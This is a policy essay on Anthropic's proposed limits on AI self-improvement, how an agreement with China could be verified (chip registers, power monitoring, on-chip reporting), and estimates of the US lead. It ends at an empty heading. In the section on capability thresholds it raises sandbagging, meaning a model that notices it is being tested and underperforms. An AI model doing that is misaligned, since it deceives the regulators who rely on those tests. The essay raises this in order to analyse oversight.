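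A waiting period would still permit a lot of acceleration. The company in the example produces three generations a year, but a 60-day wait would allow six and a 14-day wait 26. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch, in remarks reproduced by Common Dreams, that the waiting periods were "too fast" and that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. These figures support his view, at least if each generation remains as large a step as it is now. A waiting period prevents the most extreme scenarios, in which models replace each other within days, but it would not by itself provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment.

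Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* links Anthropic's choice of 14 days to pressure from investors to release models. Amodei defends the choice by saying that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting work on the next generation straight away. A company that waits alone gives its rivals some advantage. However, if work with the older model proceeds at 80 per cent of the speed possible with the new one, extending the wait from 14 days to 60 would delay Anthropic by only about nine more days per model, which it could probably accept.

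### Limits on compute, on use and on capability

A waiting period limits how a company uses a model. A law could also limit the compute used for training, or set conditions based on what the model can do.

Compute is the easiest of these to check, because a large training run uses a lot of electricity and a company knows roughly how much compute it will need before it starts. A cap could also rise on a schedule, for instance by 58 per cent a year, which would double it about every 18 months. The main weakness of a cap is that better methods let developers do more with the same compute. Anthropic expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall, so its June framework would eventually replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds. A company could also evade a cap by splitting one large training run into several that each stay below it, or by using the compute to generate training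 data instead. An effective cap would have to count all the compute that contributed to a model, including compute used for other models whose outputs it was trained on.

Limits on use directly address recursive self-improvement, but they are hard to police. A researcher who asks a new model to fix some code may be breaking the rule or doing exempt safety work, depending on what the code is for. Companies could also train a smaller model on the new one's outputs and use the smaller one during the wait, or release improvements in small steps, none of which counted as "significantly greater" capability. The start date of the waiting period would also matter a lot, because a model can be useful for research weeks before its developer declares the training finished. An embedded evaluator could catch some of this, but probably not all.

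Capability thresholds come closest to what people are worried about, but they depend on tests. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could test its model half-heartedly or train it to do badly on the regulator's questions. The model might also detect that it was being tested and perform below its ability, without anyone at the company intending it. The most informative test results come after training, when the weights already exist and somebody could steal them.

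For these reasons, relying on any one kind of limit would be a mistake. Compute works reasonably well for deciding which companies the law should cover, and capability tests are better for deciding what safeguards a particular model needs. Limits on use make sense only with evaluators inside the company.

### What Anthropic has delayed

Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision.

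The company is using the time mainly for security and alignment. It moved dozens of technical staff to this work and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It has set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal, and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Amodei considers it representative of what AI tools are now finding across the industry.

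Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying the setbacks led to "costly delays", but notes that Anthropic had continued to update its Mythos and Fable models in recent months. Freedom Bunker reports that the pause will last until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse.

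Holding back a release reduces a company's revenue but does not necessarily slow its research, because the company can keep using the unreleased model internally. Postponing pretraining does slow research, so Anthropic's six-week postponement is the clearest example of pacing among the measures it has announced. It delays the next model by about as much as a 90-day waiting period would in the table's 50 per cent column.

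Freedom Bunker reproduces a post accusing Anthropic of missing its own schedule and presenting the delay as "heroic moral restraint". It also reports that in October the company had disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its share prospectus, and had explained it as protection against theft of its weights. If so, Anthropic did not invent the delay for the November essay. But Anthropic has a commercial reason to protect weights worth billions of dollars, so the delay does not show that it would slow down when it had nothing to gain.

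### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Critics began accusing Anthropic of this long before the November essay. They gained another argument when the company went public on 19 November, eleven days before the essay appeared.

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues in economic terms that a company puts itself at a disadvantage by accepting a costly rule, but can gain if the state then imposes the rule on everyone and raises its rivals' costs. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs". The article also refers to Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory, named after the illegal alcohol sellers and preachers who both supported bans on legal sales, and says that here the same company plays both roles.

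Others make similar accusations. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel. The American Conservative argues that heavy regulation would kill new companies, and objects to the personal ties between Anthropic and its evaluators. It says METR receives some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

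The raising-rivals'-costs argument works only if the rules hurt rivals more than they hurt Anthropic. This is plausible for paperwork and audits, because a rich company can hire more lawyers. But the June framework exempts companies below its revenue and spending thresholds, so it would not put a start-up out of business in its first years. It would have more effect on a company just large enough to be covered. It could also heavily burden developers of open-weight models, who cannot recall a model after publishing it.

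The waiting period is much less convenient for a leading company. Anthropic applies its own rule to models that advance the frontier. If a law did the same, the leader would have to wait, but a competitor catching up would not. A law that measured each model against its developer's previous one would be more even-handed but would still give the leader no obvious advantage. And if Anthropic mainly wanted protection from Washington, Amodei's request that states remain free to pass stricter laws and that injured people remain free to sue would be strange.

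Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence of its intentions than its chief executive's writing, and its lobbying record is worse. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the November essay. But he says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft from October that contained none of the essay's proposals. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock believes Anthropic's leaders call the draft a mistake, an explanation he does not find plausible.

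Bullock worries that Anthropic will use its influence to keep regulation weak, whereas Il Foglio expects it to get rules strong enough to burden its competitors. Both are forms of capture, but they would lead to very different laws. Amodei has promised to make passing as much of the five principles as possible one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing the strong federal bill that the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill. He predicts that the company will oppose strong legislation, but says he would love to be wrong.

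## Stage three: agreement with China and how it would be checked

An American law would not bind a laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou, so stage three requires an agreement with China, which raises what Amodei calls "the challenges of verifying compliance". Companies in one country can rely on evaluators, a regulator and the courts to check on each other, but two rival governments have no court above them, and each would suspect the other's inspectors of spying.

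*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. But even if both governments wanted a deal, each would need to know whether the other was keeping it.

### Four levels of agreement

Amodei's September essay describes four levels of agreement, from the most realistic to the most ambitious. *Dario提全球AI限速三步计划！奥特曼马斯克第一时间支持* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, covers all four.

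At the lowest level, both governments would ban using AI to develop biological weapons. Amodei told CBS News that China and the United States could probably sign such a treaty, because "even the Chinese don't want that". In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) objects to the word "even".

An outsider could observe almost no sign of cheating on this ban. A scientist's conversation with a model leaves no trace abroad, and a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory. Neither side would seem to gain much by cheating, because a contagious pathogen could spread back to the country that released it and both governments already have nuclear weapons to deter an attack. But Soviet leaders evidently did see something to gain, since they signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme.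 Western governments learned how large it was from a scientist who defected in 1989. Ryan (2026) recounts in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that negotiators spent a decade trying to add inspections to the convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Ryan concludes that governments should start designing verification early because it is difficult.

One part of a bioweapons agreement would be easier to check, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models. American scientists can download these models and test what information they can provide about pathogens. They can also retrain the models to stop refusing such questions, as a terrorist might.

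The next level is common testing. According to 新智元, developers would put frontier models through the same tests for cyberattack, biosecurity and other serious risks before releasing them. A company could release its model sooner by skipping the tests, and a government might prefer to hide a model's hacking abilities from its rival and keep them for its own use. Outsiders would know when a model came out and could repeat the tests on the public version, though the company might have tested a different one. They would learn nothing about models that a company only used internally, so both countries could comply fully and still miss a danger like the Hugging Face attack.

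A more ambitious agreement would set a worldwide limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. According to 新智元, Amodei thinks this is just at the edge of what is possible. In other remarks, quoted in A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026), he called a speed limit on AI progress "very difficult" because of the military incentives. The two sides might agree on a waiting period like the one in his proposed law, or on a cap on the compute that each spends on automated research. Either side could gain a very large advantage by breaking the rule. A Chinese strategist could fear American military dominance, for example through AI-driven drones, as much as Amodei fears China's. An outsider would see data centres and finished products, but could not tell whether AI agents in those data centres were writing code for the next model.

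The highest level is a large joint slowdown, or even a temporary halt to training. Amodei considers such an agreement "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, and in November he rejected a pause outright. A cheater would gain more here than at any other level because its rival would have stopped advancing. But a halt is easier to check than a speed limit in one respect. If all large training runs are illegal, inspectors who find one need not work out how fast it is making progress or what the model is for.

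Each level is politically harder than the one below it, but not always harder to check. A treaty can survive if cheating is easy to detect or hardly worth the trouble. The bioweapons ban depends on the second condition. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement currently meets neither condition, so it is the hardest test for any verification system.

### What the missile talks counted

Amodei's model for the speed limit is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969. Their interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines. Each country counted the other's launchers with its own satellites, and neither had to admit inspectors. Both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them.

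The New Indian Express objects that the rate at which AI improves itself "cannot be counted from anywhere", whereas satellites can count missiles. It says nobody has built the instrument that a limit on that rate would need.

This is right about rates, but it makes SALT sound better than it was. The negotiators could not count what mattered most either, because satellites could photograph silos but not the warheads inside the missiles. The agreement therefore limited launchers but not warheads. Both countries then fitted several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals grew steeply in the 1970s while the number of launchers barely changed. The second SALT agreement, in 1979, addressed this with a rule that if a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. The US Senate never ratified the agreement, but the rule was a sensible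 way to limit warheads that satellites could not see.

An AI agreement would also have to limit something countable, and chips are the obvious candidate. Better training methods would then have the same effect as the extra warheads. If new methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a fixed number of chips could do nine times as much after two years. Amodei concedes in his essay that limits on inputs may be "gameable". Negotiators could borrow the idea of a counting rule and treat every large cluster of chips linked by fast connections as a training cluster unless its owner proved otherwise. This would put the burden of proof on the owner, who knows how the cluster is used.

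Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, draws a different lesson from SALT, which is that rivals may find it easier to agree on what everyone stands to lose than on what each could gain. A shared fear might get both sides to negotiate, but each would still want to check that the other was complying.

### What the test ban left out

In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. The negotiators had wanted to ban all tests but could not agree on how to check for underground ones. A test in the atmosphere released radioactive material that other countries could collect from the air, but a small underground explosion was hard to distinguish from an earthquake. The Americans wanted to inspect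 suspicious sites and by early 1963 had reduced their demand to seven inspections a year. The Soviets, who saw inspections as a cover for espionage, would accept no more than three.

The treaty worked for the tests it covered. Radioactive fallout, which had frightened the public, declined sharply. But the signatories moved their tests underground and kept developing weapons for decades.

An AI treaty drafted like the 1963 test ban would ban enormous training runs but leave out small experiments and automated research, because these are much harder to detect. Developers would then put more effort into whatever the treaty allowed. That could turn out worse than the shift to underground nuclear tests, which spared people most of the fallout, because automated research in a closed data centre is what worries Amodei.

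In a later treaty, signed in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. For years American officials suspected the Soviets of exceeding the limit, partly because shock waves travelled differently through the rock at the Soviet test site than at the American one. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two countries agreed on ways to measure explosions at each other's sites. Two governments that used different tests of an AI model's hacking ability could easily have the same dispute over a capability threshold, even if both acted in good faith.

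Ryan prefers the model of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, because that system was built for rivals as well as friends. It is an imperfect model for two leading powers, since the treaty requires inspections of countries without nuclear weapons but the five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, accept them only voluntarily. A closer precedent is the American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, signed in 1987, 18 years after the SALT talks began. Under that treaty, each country sent inspectors to the other's missile bases.

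### How soon inspectors would have to notice

Verification has to catch an important violation before the cheater gains a decisive advantage, but it does not need to catch every violation immediately. The time this allows depends on how fast the cheater advances. If a country improves its AI at *k* times the permitted rate and its rival notices after *t* months, the cheater has gained an extra (*k* − 1) × *t* months of progress at the permitted rate.

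A country that breaks the agreement and progresses twice as fast as its rival gains six months if the rival takes six months to notice. If automated research makes it ten times as fast, it gains 54 months in the same time, and nine months even if the rival notices after one month. No one knows whether a tenfold acceleration is achievable. But inspections that are adequate for today's AI research could become too slow if research sped up, which is a good reason to agree on a limit before then.

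### Finding the chips

A chip register would list every advanced AI chip by serial number and track its owner and location from manufacture to destruction. This is feasible because very few factories can make such chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best ones. Inspectors could compare the register with what they found in data centres, and missing chips would suggest a secret project. The register would miss chips that had already been smuggled and older chips that their owners failed to declare. China also makes its own chips, so it would have to open its factories' records to foreigners. Manufacturers already number their products, but no international register exists. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence for now, have drafted a treaty that relies heavily on tracking chips.

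A chip could also help to prove its location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a trusted server within ten milliseconds, the signal has travelled no more than about 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said in December 2025 that it had built software for tracking its chips' location, which customers could choose to install. A treaty would need compulsory location checks that owners could not fake, and even those would not show what a chip was computing.

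Electricity use reveals large data centres even if nobody declares them. The table shows roughly what a 100-day training run would need if it used Nvidia H100 chips at 40 per cent of their maximum speed and each chip required 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Newer chips need less power for the same work.

| Operations in the training run | Chips needed | Power needed |
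|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

Satellites can spot large data centres, although The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* claims that an agreement with China would be "unverifiable by its nature", partly because AI emits no gases for a satellite to detect. A 400-megawatt data centre uses as much electricity as a city. Satellites can photograph its power lines and cooling equipment during construction, and infrared cameras can pick up its heat. A four-megawatt run would be harder to detect because it would fit inside an ordinary commercial data centre or a factory. A government could also split a large run among several sites, though this would slow the run down.

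Governments can already use power monitoring to find large sites, because they have the satellites. It is less useful for working out what happens inside. When thousands of chips train a model together, they often start and stop in step, and the site's power use rises and falls with them. When chips serve customers, power use varies more with the time of day. A meter on the site could pick up these patterns, but an operator could disguise them by giving idle chips meaningless calculations, which some operators already do to protect their electrical equipment.

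### Looking inside the data centre

Inspectors who entered a data centre could count its chips, compare serial numbers with the register and examine the cables. The cables could help show whether the site was set up for training, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a small group of chips can answer a customer's question by itself. If a site was supposed to serve only customers, inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips and put seals on them.

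This would work well against a conventional training run, but less well against the methods developers now use. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, and the computation resembles ordinary use by customers. Automated research looks even more like ordinary use, because it consists largely of models writing code and reading results. The New Indian Express exaggerates when it says that a data centre training its successor looks "exactly like one answering questions about recipes", but the comparison is nearly true for automated research.

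Inspectors would also miss any site they did not know about. A treaty could let them demand access to suspicious sites at short notice, but governments hesitate to use such rights. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, and by 2025 no member had requested one. Inspection is still the most mature method in that arms-control agencies have decades of practice with it. But they still need inspectors who understand AI data centres, and rules that let them inspect without learning the owner's secrets.

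Plan A, a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, would reduce the secrecy problem by having frontier training data centres publish what they do, including model architectures and training methods. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* says this would make agreements easier to enforce. Publishing would also give away expensive research, and leading companies would object strongly. Data centres that serve customers would stay private, so the plan would need another way to ensure that nobody was running automated research in them.

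On-chip reporting would check computation without an inspector on site. A secure part of the chip would record how much work the chip had done and which other chips it was connected to, then sign the record with a secret key so that the owner could not alter it. The chip could also store a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights change. These records could reveal an undeclared training run on declared chips and might help to enforce a waiting period. They would not show why a researcher asked a model to write some code. Older chips lack the necessary features, and an owner with physical control of a chip has plenty of time to attack it.

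Part of this technology exists. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can already prove to a customer that they are genuine and are running approved software. But each government would have to trust the chips' reports, which would be difficult. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including the possibility of tracking it or shutting it down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had any such "backdoor". American officials would be no more willing to rely on reports from a Huawei chip. Monitoring devices outside the chip might be more acceptable, because engineers from both countries could design them and take them apart together, and operators could add them to existing data centres.

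To let inspectors check a training run, a developer would declare the code and data it used and save copies of the model at regular points. Inspectors would choose some stretches of the run at random, repeat the computation and check whether they got the same weights. They would need to repeat only a small part of the run. If one per cent of the stretches were false, 300 random checks would have a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, of finding at least one of them.

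Researchers have tried versions of this on small models. For frontier models, inspectors would need a secure facility that both sides trusted, since they would be handling the developer's most valuable secrets. Chips also give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so both sides would have to agree on how much difference to tolerate. The method covers only what a developer declares. It becomes much more powerful when combined with a register, because the owner of each registered chip would then have to account for all its working time.

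### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Employees can report activity that instruments cannot detect. An engineer knows whether colleagues are using a new model to design its successor, which a power meter cannot show. A treaty could require each country to protect employees who report violations and to let inspectors interview staff privately.

A promise to protect whistleblowers would be easier to believe in some countries than in others. An engineer who revealed a secret state project in China would risk a long prison sentence, and Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that an American who exposed a classified programme would fare well. The disputed dismissals at OpenAI suggest that even employees of private companies may hesitate to speak out. Relying on whistleblowers requires no new technology, but nobody can be sure that one will come forward, or how soon. The Soviet biological weapons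 programme, for example, ran for well over a decade before the 1989 defection.

Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared sites with satellites, intercepted messages, purchase records and spies. They already do this without a treaty, so it is the only method available immediately. A Plebe's Site argues that this method would fail because careful developers work on computers cut off from the internet. That isolation would make electronic spying harder, but it would not hide a power station or stop every employee from talking. A greater weakness is that intelligence can be wrong. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that had ended years earlier. An agency that is right may still be unable to prove it without exposing its source, and the accused government can deny the charge.

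### Time to prepare

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, concludes that states could eventually check rules on large-scale AI by combining six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. If each had a 50 per cent chance of missing a violation, and they were fully independent, all six would miss it less than two per cent of the time. However, a secret data centre could defeat several of them at once, making the chance of a miss much higher. Baker and colleagues also warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined cheating.

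That warning makes an early agreement on large training runs much more plausible than one on the speed of recursive self-improvement. Governments could use satellites, declarations and visits to known sites to check a limit on the largest runs, even if these methods missed smaller ones. A limit on the speed of self-improvement would also require trustworthy records of what the chips were computing, and perhaps why. The American company with the best record of openness so far still restricts six evaluators it invited in, so it seems unlikely that either government will soon give its rival more access than that.

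IFP (the Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work) recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures before either side has agreed to a limit. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical capacity for verification together. This preparation commits nobody to slowing down, and engineers could start by testing monitoring devices on old chips that hold no secrets. If they wait until governments have agreed on a limit, the work could easily use up the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

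## How far behind China is, and how much delay that allows

Until governments have a verification system they trust, American companies that slow down cannot count on China to do the same, so how long they can delay depends on how far ahead of China they are.

The lead works like a budget. Each month of delay costs a month of lead, unless the delay also holds up Chinese companies, in which case it costs less. The following formula is only an illustration and does not come from Amodei or his critics:

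remaining lead = *L* − *D* × (1 − *s*)

Here *L* is the current lead in months, *D* is the number of months American companies delay, and *s* is the share of that delay that also slows Chinese companies. *s* ranges from 0, where Chinese companies don't slow down at all, to 1, where they lose as much time as American companies and the lead stays the same.

If American companies are nine months ahead and all of them copy Anthropic's six-week postponement, the lead falls to 7.5 months if *s* is 0 and to 8.25 months if *s* is 0.5, which is a small loss. But a 12-month delay would use up the entire lead unless *s* was above 0.25, and a 24-month delay would use it up unless *s* was above 0.625. Whether Amodei can have his extra year or two without China's help depends on *L* and *s*, and people disagree about both.

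### Estimates of the lead

Analysts usually measure the American lead by working out how long ago the best American model performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. The research institute Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, which it used in April to evaluate DeepSeek's new V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). The tests covered cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

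Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but Alibaba has kept some of its models closed and OpenAI has published the weights of a few of its own. Mozilla based its estimate on METR's measurements of how long a task each model can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The UK's AI Security Institute, as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated the gap only for hacking.

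| Who made the estimate | When | What they compared | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | About 4 months |
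| AI Security Institute, cited by The Decoder | July 2026 | Open-weight and leading models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, cited by Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Amodei, cited by Freedom Bunker | November 2026 | American companies and Chinese models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

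Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months. Amodei's figures are for the largest lead he thinks American companies usually have, so his estimate of the average lead would be lower.

The lead has also changed less than the headlines suggest. Recorded Future, a security company, estimated it at three to six months in 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the same range in April 2026, according to China Services Info's *Report affirms China's AI rise* (2026). However, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models had caught up somewhat on hacking, where they had been six to ten months behind at the start of 2025.

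### Kimi K3 and the choice of test

In July America's lead seemed for a few weeks to have disappeared. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). American officials had taken comfort in a lead of six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

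By mid-September, Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) attributes the drop to newer releases from American companies. The gap between the two countries will therefore look unusually small if it is measured on the day of a big Chinese release.

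The choice of test makes an even bigger difference. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. At the time, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot's list of 35 benchmarks left out hacking and biology. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Even the figure from Epoch's index is quite uncertain, because scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's score from a handful of early results. The 90 per cent confidence interval spans about three and a half months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate.

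The gap looked much larger on hacking. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a test by the American and British institutes, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models. CAISI warns that Kimi K3's result comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, while the other models took a wider range of tests.

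Tests that developers cannot study beforehand also tend to show a bigger gap. In October, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that private questions or hidden answers made up 60 per cent of it. The best open-weight model went from three points behind the leader to 12, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). The new index also gives more weight to agent tasks, so leaked questions may not explain the whole change. By late November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and the leading American one 65, as Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports. But on another ranking, the Respan Index, the same Chinese model is only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Freedom Bunker.

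Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reported that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". Part of its evidence came from Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The best American model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464, a difference of 2.7 per cent, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026). The percentage means very little because the scale has no natural zero. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point difference means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time, which is a real but small advantage. These votes are also a poor test of which model is better at hacking or at running a research project for days.

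### Looking forward, and counting unreleased models

The important question for a plan to slow down is how long Chinese companies will take to reach the current American level. scaling01 extrapolated recent trends to predict when Chinese companies would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from the public. On those trends, Moonshot and Z.ai would each match it around the end of December, almost nine months after the announcement. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gave 11 months. These figures are longer than the backward-looking ones because Mythos Preview was well ahead of the models Kimi K3 could match. They are also less certain, since the trends could change.

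Epoch dates models by their public release, which probably understates the American lead. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead for this reason, and mentions evidence that Chinese companies tend to rush their models out. The nine-month lead in the example above is Epoch's average plus these two months. The true lead may be even longer. Freedom Bunker repeats claims, from people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, that both companies have unreleased models far more capable than any they have sold.

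Unreleased models also make the lead hard to monitor. American officials could ask Anthropic about its unreleased models, but would have to guess about DeepSeek's.

### How much an American slowdown would slow China

Chinese companies benefit from following the leading AI companies. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who rides just behind the leader and can keep up with less effort because there is less wind. If the leading companies slow down, Chinese companies lose some of that benefit.

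Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is the best-documented kind of help. Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that researchers like the method because it produces large amounts of training data automatically. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. About 13 million of these were MiniMax's, which focused on coding. In September, Anthropic attributed a much larger campaign, of 151 million exchanges, to Alibaba. Anthropic wants tighter restrictions on China, and several Chinese labs deny depending on distillation. But the FBI and two other US agencies made similar accusations in September, according to The Korea Times.

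Chinese companies can also learn from American work without using an American model. Once one lab has shown that something is possible, others know where to put their effort. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, although little information was public. ChinaTalk adds that frontier companies pay high prices for new training datasets, which their suppliers may sell to others for much less a few months later.

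The gap in compute gives a rough idea of how much China gains by following American work. According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimates that leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, which would make the expected lead longer. IFP thinks distillation cuts about 6.5 months from the 13-month lead. ChinaTalk concludes that China is actually six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work.

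MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that better methods will reduce the compute needed to match an existing model roughly 20-fold over the next year. At that rate, a company with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could match today's frontier in about 11 months, close to IFP's 13 months. But many of the improved methods come from American labs. If those labs did less research, the compute needed might fall more slowly, which would delay their Chinese competitors.

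The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the current US lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. This implies an *s* of 0.67 for a four-month lead, 0.5 for six months and 0.33 for eight. ChinaTalk's figures also imply about 0.5. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates are judgements based on sparse evidence, and nobody has observed what Chinese companies do when American companies stop.

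Beren (2026) writes in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that training on a frontier model's outputs gives a new reasoning model a very good start, but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Beren strongly disagrees that this progress would stop or slow substantially without access to American models.

Kimi K3 gives this view some support. In July, it matched Anthropic's best public model at writing kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently a model uses its chips. It also led in front-end coding, and a company cannot get ahead of a model just by copying it. However, because computers can check automatically whether code works, a company could start from American outputs and then use reinforcement learning to go further. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies have taken more from American models in coding than in any other area.

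Chinese engineers have invented efficient methods of their own. ChinaTalk acknowledges this but cites an argument by Anson Ho of Epoch that labs with little compute are unlikely to improve their software faster than labs with a lot of it, since they can run fewer experiments. This seems right as a general rule, but Chinese companies could still make steady progress without help, and a low estimate of *s* requires only that.

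Events in late 2026 might eventually help settle the matter. American companies made distillation harder in the autumn, and by the end of November Tom's Hardware was reporting that the gap could grow to nine months. But Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips at the same time, which makes *s* harder to measure.

The value of *s* also depends on how American companies slow down. If they keep training but release their models later, Chinese companies have less to learn from, while research inside the American labs continues. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true gap and possibly widen it. If American companies limit their own research, they lose some of the lead, but the loss may be small because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute. IFP estimates that a 16-fold compute advantage, or four doublings, gives a 13-month lead. Giving up half of their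 compute would therefore shorten the American companies' lead by only about three months.

A waiting period before a developer's capabilities researchers can use a new model would not by itself stop the company from selling access to it. Chinese companies could then distil the model while those researchers were still waiting. The AI Futures Project considers it an advantage of such rules that the public may get new models before a lab's own researchers do, because society has more time to react. But early public access is a drawback for preserving the lead over China, and a law would need to deal with it.

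### How long a delay the lead could cover

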